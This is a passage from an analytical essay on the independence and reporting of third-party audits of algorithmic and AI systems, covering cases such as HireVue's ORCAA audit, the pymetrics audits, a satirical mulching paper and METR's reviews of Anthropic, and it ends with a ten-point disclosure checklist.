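Concern about technology companies' influence on academics predates these studies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared the companies' research funding with the tobacco industry's. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.

From 1954, tobacco companies funded research through a council with distinguished scientific advisers. By 1986 the council boasted of spending over $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The lawyers who usually controlled the money refused to fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The companies could then cite this funding, including in court, as proof that they acted responsibly.

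Abdalla and Abdalla checked how many of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from large technology companies. Of the professors whose funding they could establish, 52% had. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 58%, rising to 97% when past jobs, internships and support during graduate study were included.

These numbers show that such links were normal at four elite departments, but the percentages are based on few people. The 97% is 32 of 33 people and leaves out another 16 whose history was unclear. The difference between 52% and 58% is about two people, so it gives no reason to think that companies singled out ethics researchers for funding.

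Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several weaknesses in the comparison. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to show that smoking killed someone than that a ranking algorithm damaged a democracy. Internal documents that came out in court revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, but there is no equivalent collection for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to manipulate academics. They also admit to using tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", after early readers had refused to take conflicts of interest seriously. That reaction may have got people's attention, but it is not evidence about Google.

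Scientists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, so they lost little by refusing its money, but an auditor who refuses every tie to an AI company can't examine its unreleased models. Drug companies are a closer comparison than tobacco companies, since they make useful products and control much of the evidence about them.

### Would it be better to refuse every tie?

Abdalla and Abdalla want financial independence to be a requirement for anyone who studies technology's effects on society. They prefer separation to disclosure because they think disclosure only tells people that a problem exists. But they accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and they look to legislation to force companies to grant it. Their own acknowledgements show how hard separation is, since one of them had interned at Google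 and received funding from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

A ban on payment would also exclude people without other funding, which is partly why the pymetrics auditors accepted a fee. METR can refuse fees because it has large donors, though Elizabeth Barnes of METR says it still has to pay enough to attract people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies. A small university group without such donors could not refuse fees.

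The claim that nobody competent would be left is too strong for social media research. Most of the authors in the 2026 study had no detectable ties, and papers on how platforms work, a relatively independent group, received about twice as many citations each as papers on sharing misinformation. Independent researchers can clearly do influential work when they can get the data themselves, but they can't get data on a company's internal safety monitoring that way.

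Evaluators can therefore give up a company's money more easily than its access, and the Gujarat experiment suggests a way to weaken the link between the two. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluators, set their fees and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Evaluators would still be paid and see confidential material, but a company could not reward a friendly one with the next contract. In Gujarat, the scheme worked under a regulator that could already require plants to be audited. Unless a regulator had similar legal power over AI companies, a company could refuse to admit an evaluator it had not chosen.

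## Can a careful audit make a harmful system look acceptable?

An auditor with no ties to a company could still do harm by improving a system that nobody should have built. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made this point in *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire in the form of a research paper, for which they invented the company, the system and all the data.

They pose as researchers working with Logan-Nolan Industries, a multinational that turns old people into food. The company has run short of volunteers, so its software now searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections. A second program picks out those who look over 60 in photographs, and drones collect them for "mulching". When focus groups dislike the plan, the company invites the researchers in on better terms than any real auditors had in the cases above. It gives them full access to the development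 team, puts them in touch with senior managers, adopts what they propose, and gives up its right to sue outsiders who examine its software.

### The joke as an argument

The researchers judge whether the system is fair (free of discriminatory bias), accountable (answerable to the people it affects) and transparent (open about how and why it reaches decisions).

To test fairness, they run the system on 900 photographs of employees and relatives, who "consented" through their employment contracts. It mostly selects white men who are not transgender. The company's engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour.

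| Share selected for mulching | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Lowest of the 30 groups | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Highest of the 30 groups | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Simple average of the 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The gap between groups shrinks because the risk rises for everyone except white cisgender men, whose risk stays the same. If the groups were equal in size, the system would have selected 81 of the 900 people before the audit and about 447 after it. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off.

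The repaired system would still fail the four-fifths rule for combined groups. 43.1% of Latino cisgender men avoid selection, compared with 58.8% of white non-binary people, a ratio of 0.73. A diligent auditor could point this out and have the engineers repair the system again, but that would do nothing for the people still being selected.

For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a customer service operator hears the appeal. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. The company cannot bring anyone back, but it offers a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, and a public website lets people upload their photographs and data to see how the model would score them. The company willingly pays for all this because the notices advertise the programme and the website collects more data.

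Near the end, Keyes and colleagues set out the objections a reader should have had from the start. The researchers have treated a moral question as a technical fault and have never asked whether anyone should be killing old people. They have accepted the company's priorities and given its actions "the stamp of scientific approval".

### How far the argument reaches

The satire shows that a system can pass checks for fairness, accountability and transparency without being legitimate. One clear counterexample is enough to prove this, and it can be invented, because the argument is about what the checks would allow.

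A defender of the checks could reply that the satire uses feeble versions of them. People get ten seconds to object, but they presumably can't refuse, since the company would then be back to relying on volunteers, and that hardly counts as accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses work by Birhane and colleagues to describe a fuller version, in which auditors must also ask why they are assessing a system and what the assessment is for. Auditors who asked this would catch the problem with the mulching machine, but only because the question of purpose would be back in the audit, and the parties to a real audit can agree to leave it out.

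The satire does not show that all collaboration is wrong. There is no acceptable way to mulch people, but employers have to choose between applicants somehow, and some ways of doing so are fairer than others. To apply the argument to a real company, a critic would have to show that its system's purpose is indefensible, not just that the system works badly.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies' facial analysis products on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon for errors in labelling faces as male or female. On that task, the gap in accuracy between their best and worst groups was now 0.5 percentage points or less, compared with 19.1 points at Clarifai, which had not faced such criticism. But when Microsoft's and Amazon's products guessed people's ages, the gap was about 29 points. The companies had apparently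 improved performance on the task that auditors measured and neglected other tasks.

Raji and colleagues doubt that labelling people's gender was the right task to improve, because it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the label is accurate. Two members of the team had conducted the *Gender Shades* audit, so they were partly criticising their own work. The team recommends that auditors first question what a product is for. They think an audit can justify halting a product's release, but a good result isn't enough to justify going ahead.

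### What HireVue's auditors examined

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and games. The company drew heavy criticism for analysing applicants' faces, including a 2019 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, or ORCAA, audited one use of the software. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the firm, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on the dangers of algorithms.

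ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers the company's "pre-built" assessments for people at the start of their careers. These score applicants in eight areas, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest scorers go on to an interview, the lowest are rejected, and a person reviews the rest.

The auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked each how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. Then they worked with HireVue to rank the concerns, and listed steps the company would take. They did not analyse HireVue's code or training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access in any way.

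On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release.

| | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" |
| Coverage | "not a comprehensive audit"; excludes custom assessments | Names the early-career assessment but not the exclusions |
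| How typical the case was | "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business | "a representative use case" |
| Whether the company had made its repairs | The auditors accepted its assurances without checking | Not mentioned |

In the report, "the assessments" meant the pre-built ones. HireVue put its own name in brackets, which made the sentence sound like a verdict on all its products. A careful reader could still have learned from the next sentence of the press release that the auditors had looked at only one assessment. But describing that assessment as "representative" contradicts what the auditors wrote. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's website, called it a representative *pre-built* assessment, which is easier to defend.

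Readers had to accept restrictive terms to download the report. *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), Alex Engler's article for Fast Company, reposted by Jonathan Low, explains that Engler could not quote the report because he had been forced to agree not to share it. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, Zuloaga denied that this was a true non-disclosure agreement and said HireVue did not want people to quote the report "haphazardly". HireVue could therefore publicise a favourable half-sentence, while a critic who had accepted its terms could not quote the qualifications.

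The auditors did little in public to correct the impression. O'Neil declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not comment. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) only directed readers to HireVue for the report.

### HireVue's side

Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, denied in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that the company had mischaracterised the audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, linked the complaints to a lack of legal standards for releasing such reports.

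The parties also disagree about who wanted such a narrow audit. Engler writes that ORCAA had proposed wider audits, but Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use. The report records only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case.

Appel defended the narrow scope to TechTarget, arguing that auditors can explore one context deeply and should do more audits if a single audit feels too narrow. HireVue did commission others. In one, according to HireVue, a psychologist interviewed its scientists and reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of documents. For another, HireVue (2023) hired a consulting firm to test its algorithms for bias by race, gender and the two combined. Appel's argument is a good defence of examining one product, but it doesn't explain why the auditors didn't examine that product's data and code.

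Frida Polli of pymetrics called her company's audit and HireVue's "night and day" and said that in HireVue's, "nobody confirmed anything". Her criticism is mostly fair, but she was a competitor and she exaggerated too. She told TechTarget that auditors had examined the entire pymetrics platform, when they could rerun only one model. She also described models that met the four-fifths rule as "basically free of bias".

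The audit may still have helped some applicants. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, and ORCAA reports that this closed the gap.

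This repair uncomfortably resembles the mulching machine's. HireVue made the rates of human review more equal, but the report does not show whether the affected applicants got better or worse scores as a result. The company had checked that its training data contained enough short answers to score them accurately. Readers would need the applicants' results from before and after the change to know whether it helped.

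HireVue announced the audit and said at the same time that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments, though it described the two as independent. It had made that change in early 2020 and was still phasing facial analysis out of older models when it published the audit. Parker told VentureBeat that the decision followed negative news coverage and an internal finding that the benefit did not justify the concern. Public criticism therefore probably did more than the audit to remove the most disputed feature.

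Kahn (2021) was more favourable in a Fortune column, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*. Kahn thought HireVue seemed sincere, and ORCAA similarly wrote that volunteering for an audit and acting on it was "evidence that HireVue cares" about fairness. This evidence is weak, because a company that cared only about its reputation might do the same. Kahn also pointed out that the alternative to HireVue's software is human hiring, which is also badly flawed. That is a good reason to compare the software with human recruiters, but the audit did not do so.

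### When an audit becomes audit washing

Audit washing means using a narrow or weak audit to make a system look more acceptable than the evidence warrants. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the German Marshall Fund, Goodman and Trehu (2022) compare it to greenwashing, in which a company gains a reputation for protecting the environment through trivial steps. They warn that an inadequate audit can falsely assure people that a company is complying with laws and norms, and even excuse the harms the audit was supposed to reduce.

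HireVue's press release fits this definition, although ORCAA had stated the audit's limits plainly. A company's publicity can therefore make an audit misleading after the auditors have finished. Meta's account of its election studies raised the same problem.

Goodman and Trehu also discuss a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors criticised the company severely in an 89-page report in 2020, but nothing obliged Facebook to follow their recommendations, and it said it would not make every change. This failure differs from HireVue's because the report told readers that the company had serious problems, and so gave little false assurance itself. Facebook could still claim credit for commissioning it.

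Engler's analysis for Brookings suggests that clear standards would help, and that HireVue's audit might not qualify as an audit under them. But vague standards can make the problem worse. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five audits that US forensic laboratories conducted on DNA analysis software before using it in criminal cases. The developers of the relevant standard wanted auditors to restrict the software's use wherever tests revealed failures. None of the five audits did so, yet all could count as compliant. The standard often required laboratories only to "address" or "consider" an issue, which they could do with little or no testing.

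In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside limits that the laboratories' own audits had established. In another case, a judge counted compliance with standards in favour of admitting the results. A laboratory that follows the standard but sets no limits based on failures could therefore gain credibility in court while giving defendants fewer grounds to object. Jin and colleagues studied only five public reports and did not show that the software had produced a wrong result in any particular case.

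### The case for refusing, and the replies to it

A developer that engages respected researchers benefits from their reputation, even if they find only small faults. Researchers who refuse keep their reputation out of the developer's publicity and may draw attention to the system's purpose. According to Engler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, resigned in 2019 because the company resisted dropping video analysis. HireVue began dropping facial analysis within months. Nobody has shown that the resignation caused this, but it put his objection on record, which an adviser working quietly inside the company could not have done.

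If researchers refuse to audit a system, it may keep running with nobody examining it. Brundage and colleagues argue that without rigorous audits of AI companies, the public must either take the companies at their word or rely on unreliable signals, such as how trustworthy their leaders seem. Some companies would welcome a refusal. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers often turn her away because if she found a problem they couldn't fix, the company would lose "plausible deniability".

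Ethical objections may also have less influence on developers than researchers hope. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used published literature, an incident database and a practitioner survey to study why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They found six kinds of reason: ethical concerns, feedback from the people involved, technical difficulties, changes within the organisation, limited resources and legal worries. Many real decisions had little to do with ethics. A researcher who shows that a product doesn't work or may be illegal could therefore be more effective at stopping it than one who refuses to take part on principle, though showing this may require access.

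Another reply is that researchers can accept the work but reserve the right to recommend withdrawing the system. Appel told TechTarget that ORCAA's suggested fixes can include removing an algorithm. Having that right would remove the main defect in the mulching audit, which could only make the machine better. But a company can ignore a private recommendation and still advertise that it was audited, so the researchers also need the right to publish what they recommend.

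Researchers who refuse to collaborate with a developer can still test some systems without its consent, but companies can make this harder. Raji and colleagues report that after public audits, IBM removed facial recognition from its public interface and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Both changes made the products harder to test, even though business customers might still have been using them.

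### When researchers should decline

Before agreeing to an audit, researchers could imagine that the system has passed every check in the proposed scope. If they would still want the developer to shut it down, they should decline unless they can examine the system's purpose and publicly recommend withdrawing it. This test rules out helping with the mulching machine but allows audits of most hiring software. Reasonable people will disagree about how it applies to software that labels gender.

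They should also decline if the developer can suppress a bad result, or advertise a good one without letting them correct its claims. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before publication. Refusing every such audit is too strict as a general rule, because pymetrics could read its auditors' findings in advance but could not change them. A veto over publication is much more dangerous. METR accepted one for its review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, published on 20 October 2026. METR disclosed the veto, but readers might never have heard of the review if Anthropic had used it.

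Researchers need not refuse an audit just because its scope is narrow. The pymetrics auditors agreed not to judge whether the games predicted job performance, but still learned a good deal about the company's fairness test. The danger of misleading the public is greater when the audit excludes the question the public is asking and the developer plans to present it as an answer to that question. Researchers can ask in advance what the company hopes to announce. If their access could not support that announcement, and the company won't change the access or the announcement, they should turn the work down.

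A private refusal achieves little if a less demanding auditor then takes the job. Researchers should therefore settle these questions before they sign a confidentiality agreement, which may prevent them from explaining why they withdrew.

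## How should these engagements be written up?

Researchers who negotiate good terms and do careful work can still leave readers with the wrong impression. Most public knowledge of cooperative audits comes from case studies, each of one engagement with one developer, and readers can easily mistake a few of these for evidence about developers in general.

### What one case can establish

A case study is good evidence of how a process worked, and it can prove that a fault existed. The pymetrics auditors found that the company's live system did not repeat the fairness test on new models, and that finding doesn't depend on examining a second company. One case can also refute a sweeping claim, such as that no company would agree to a fairness audit by an outside team. Wilson and colleagues carried one out with a willing company, and thought it might be the first such audit to be publicly documented.

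One case cannot show how common a fault is. Bommasani and colleagues had more than four million applications, enough to estimate how often pymetrics's models had adverse impact. But they all came from one vendor, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to other methods, such as software that screens résumés. More applications to pymetrics would not have solved this problem. A study of a willing company also cannot show how unwilling ones behave, and Bommasani and colleagues know of no workable way to get other vendors' data.

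Causes are also hard to establish from one case. Wilson and colleagues argue that their audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already documented practices that outsiders could check objectively. They add that hiring is tightly regulated and that its compliance measures are fairly easy to turn into a test. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require comparing pymetrics with a company that lacked these advantages. If the explanations are right, the method may work less well at AI laboratories, where there is no agreed measure of the risks that METR studies.

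### Why published audits can look too good

Suppose 20 developers each have one system, and 10 of the systems have serious faults. Developers give auditors access to 80% of the sound systems but only 20% of the faulty ones. The auditors never make a mistake, and they publish every result unless a developer withdraws.

| Systems examined | Sound | Faulty | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, if nobody could refuse | 10 | 10 | 50% |
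| Only those whose developers admit auditors | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Those left after both faulty ones withdraw silently | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Eight of the ten published audits report a pass, although only half of all the systems are sound. If the developers of the two faulty systems read a private draft and then withdraw without announcing it, readers see only eight audits, each correctly reporting that its own system passed.

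When half of all systems are sound, the share of published passes is:

share that pass = a ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the rate at which developers admit auditors to sound systems, and b is the rate for faulty ones. These rates affect the pass rate only through their ratio. If developers admitted auditors to 40% of the sound systems and 10% of the faulty ones, there would be half as many audits, but the pass rate would still be 80%.

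The admission rates are invented, and the real ones could be much closer together. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is faulty can't base its decision about whom to let in on that. But pymetrics had been testing its own models against the four-fifths rule before it invited the auditors to check them, so it had good reason to expect a pass.

Readers could correct for some of this if they knew who had refused. Suppose auditors approached 20 developers, ten refused, and eight of the ten audited systems were sound. Then between 8 and 18 of the 20 systems are sound, or 40% to 90%. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure, and readers who saw it would be less likely to treat 80% as an estimate for the whole industry.

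Silent withdrawal is harder to correct for afterwards. There are so few leading AI companies that a line such as "one company left the pilot" might identify the company. Researchers could avoid this by naming every participant when the work starts, before anyone knows the results. Two earlier projects were made public in a similar way: the chief executive of pymetrics told a magazine about the planned audit in advance, and Facebook announced the election study in 2020. If either project had produced nothing, people would have known to ask why. However, some companies might refuse to join on those terms.

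### Writing with the developer's employees

Four of the pymetrics paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. Wilson and colleagues use a footnote to separate the company's role from the audit's methods and results. They explain there that "we" refers to the auditors and that they describe the company's work in the third person. They list the manuscript's design, background and discussion among the company's contributions.

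This is more than many joint papers offer. A reader can tell who ran each test. The timing is also reassuring, because the two sides agreed to write the paper only after the audit was over.

Some doubt remains about who wrote the rest of the text. The section "Designing the Audit" gives the parties' exclusions and the reasons for them. If company staff helped write the reasons for leaving out intersectional groups, the footnote would still be accurate, because the exclusions are arguably neither methods nor results. The verdict that pymetrics passed appears under "Conclusion and Discussion", and the company contributed to the discussion. By the footnote's rule, the "we" in that verdict means only the auditors, but readers can't tell how much the company shaped the surrounding sentences.

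The footnote also doesn't cover the choice of which results to leave out. As described earlier, the joint paper omits the figures for an alternative method that had performed slightly better in the auditors' report. Omitting a figure for brevity can change what readers conclude, even though it doesn't alter any result.

People who cite the work tend to leave out details like these. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues attribute the audit to "external researchers in a pymetrics-funded study" who inspected seven models. They mention the funding but not the co-authors from the company. Their count of seven also seems to include the customised model, although the auditors did not extend their verdict to customised models.

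Bommasani and colleagues had no company co-authors. They thank five people, including the former pymetrics chief executive Frida Polli, for help with accessing and understanding the data. Keeping employees off the author list makes a paper look more independent, but it can hide how much the researchers relied on them. An employee who wrote essential code should probably be an author and take responsibility for it.

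Publishing the outsiders' own report first seems to offer better protection than avoiding joint papers. The joint paper can then state who drafted each section, who decided what to omit, and who makes the final decision if the authors disagree. In Meta's election project, the lead academics made that decision.

### What to report

A write-up should cover ten points.

1. Who proposed the work. A developer that asks for an audit may want something to announce, and researchers who ask for one may already suspect a fault.
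2. Who set the scope, and whether the developer could refuse a question. Meta turned down experiments with new features, but someone who saw only finished experiments might suppose that nobody had suggested any.
3. What the parties excluded, and why. Readers may otherwise take silence for a clean result. Wilson and colleagues list ten exclusions and give reasons for most of them.
4. Payment and ties, including free computing, recent jobs, job offers, relatives and the evaluator's own donors. A statement that covers only fees misses most of the ways in which a company can matter to a researcher.
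5. Which staff and materials the researchers saw, with numbers. Nobody can compare "unprecedented" access with anything, but fifteen interviews is a figure that readers can weigh.
6. Who selected the samples, and from what list. A developer that picks them can pick its best work, and a random draw proves little if no outsider saw the list.
7. What the developer redacted, and which conclusions depend on it. Readers can't otherwise tell a missing detail from missing proof.
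8. Who could review, veto or leave, and whether anyone did. An unused veto can still affect a report if the authors cut what they expect the company to reject.
9. What the researchers recommended. A developer can quietly ignore advice that nobody published.
10. What the developer did about it, and when. Otherwise readers may assume that it repaired every fault the researchers found.

Some of this takes little space. In two short paragraphs at the top of METR's review of 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues state what they had read, what rights Anthropic had over the text and whether it had used them. They add that they changed none of their conclusions but made minor changes, mostly to wording, after feedback from Anthropic. Readers have to trust that those changes were minor. METR avoided that problem with its two versions of the Opus 4.6 review, each of which has an appendix on the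 process and the differences between the versions.

A short statement about redactions can mislead readers who don't know what counts as important. METR wrote at the start of its report on the four-company pilot that, except where noted, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Companies had also removed supporting details without a note, but METR mentioned this only further down, so a reader who stops at the opening statement won't know about it.

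Write-ups are more useful when they mark which conclusions rest on evidence readers cannot see. METR's reviewers tried to do this throughout their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. They also disclosed that some of the evidence came from other collaborations with Anthropic, which readers could not have guessed from the report under review.

### How this compares with the evaluators' own standard

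The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of AI evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the network's public launch, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. The forum's standard is AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Operating conditions determine whether an evaluation should count as independent, while a reporting checklist gives readers the facts to judge for themselves.

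Evaluators can clearly disclose the terms of an engagement even when those terms limit their editorial control. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. METR's October review would fail that condition because Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR reported this veto power clearly.

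The letter also calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms. The ten points are largely a more detailed version of this. The signatories also suggest reporting where evaluators disagreed with one another or with the company's employees, which is worth adding to the ten points. It would become more useful as companies admit more evaluators. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR.

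AEF-1 has drawn its most pointed criticism over conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), who also led the research on undisclosed ties in social media studies, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 is lenient about family, friends and colleagues and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

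The example combines several gaps in one person, so it shows what a rule might let through, not how often this happens. It is still a good test for a disclosure form. A form that covered only current employment and shares would miss nearly all the problems with this evaluator, which is why the point above about payment and ties is so long.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. A reporting checklist can't either. Almost all evaluators would like to be invited back, so readers learn little when one of them discloses it.

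### Four engagements against the checklist

In the table, "unstated" means the researchers' main paper omits the point. METR opened its November assessment with a redaction summary and described its process later, so "not in opening summary" marks points a reader would have to look for in the body.

| | pymetrics audit, 2020 | pymetrics study, 2026 | Meta election study | METR at Anthropic, November 2026 |
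|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Unstated | Unstated | Grew out of Social Science One, whose founders recommended the two lead academics | Not in opening summary |
| Who set the scope | Both sides, by contract | A plan attached to the data agreement; who drafted it is unstated | The academics, though Meta could reject designs on some grounds | Not in opening summary |
| Exclusions | Ten listed; no reason given for leaving out retesting | Job performance and final hiring decisions, for lack of data | New features and some network data, known from Wagner's account | Estimate covers only well-specified tasks |
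| Payment and ties | $104,465 to the university; earlier ties unstated | No fee in the agreement; funding and ties unstated | Meta paid for data collection but not the academics; some had earlier Meta grants | No fee; free tokens |
| Staff and materials | A day with staff, eight notebooks, one full dataset; number of staff unstated | 4.2 million application records; help from company data scientists | Tables that Meta's staff built from raw records | About 15 interviews and a range of internal data |
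| Who selected samples | pymetrics drew five projects; who picked two others is unstated | pymetrics supplied the records; whether they cover all clients is unstated | Meta invited users, and volunteers took part | Not in opening summary |
| Redactions | One, on how the company trained its models | Whether pymetrics removed anything is unstated | Meta requested changes to one paper; another omitted the emergency feed measures | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
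| Review and exit | 30 days' notice, no power to edit; early exit unstated | 30 days' review; either side could leave on 30 days' notice | Meta could read papers first and request limited changes | Anthropic could redact non-public information; exit not in opening summary |
| Recommendations | Publish the validation studies | Four, for regulators, auditors and legislators | Findings about effects, not advice to Meta | Clearer wording about the pace of progress |
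| What the developer did | Unstated | Unstated | Planned no similar study for 2024 | Declared its threshold met five days later; METR's influence is unproven |

Researchers could fill some of these gaps with a single sentence. Bommasani and colleagues disclose which AI models they used to write code and edit text, but they don't say in their closing statements who funded the work. They also don't say whether the 156 employers in their data were all of pymetrics's clients. Wilson and colleagues reported more than 600 active client engagements in the first ten months of 2020, while the later data contain 555 models from four years. An engagement may not correspond to one model, so the difference doesn't prove that records are missing, but readers can't rule it out.

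The contracts can supply some of what a paper leaves out. Nobody states who proposed the 2026 study, but the agreement required the researchers to present their results in a form suited to several audiences, including pymetrics's "current and prospective clients". The company evidently hoped the findings would help sales.

The developer's response is the hardest point to report, because researchers usually publish before the developer has done much about the findings. They could commit to publishing an update after a fixed period, such as a year. The pymetrics contracts would have made that difficult, since both required the researchers to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the end date. Unless the researchers had negotiated renewed access, an update would have depended on the company's own account.

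Researchers also need to settle most of these points before they start. METR could tell readers about Anthropic's redactions only because its terms allowed it. Another clause worth copying, from the 2026 pymetrics agreement, barred each side from using the other's name in publicity about the agreement without written consent. With a similar clause, HireVue's auditors could have objected to the press release before it went out.
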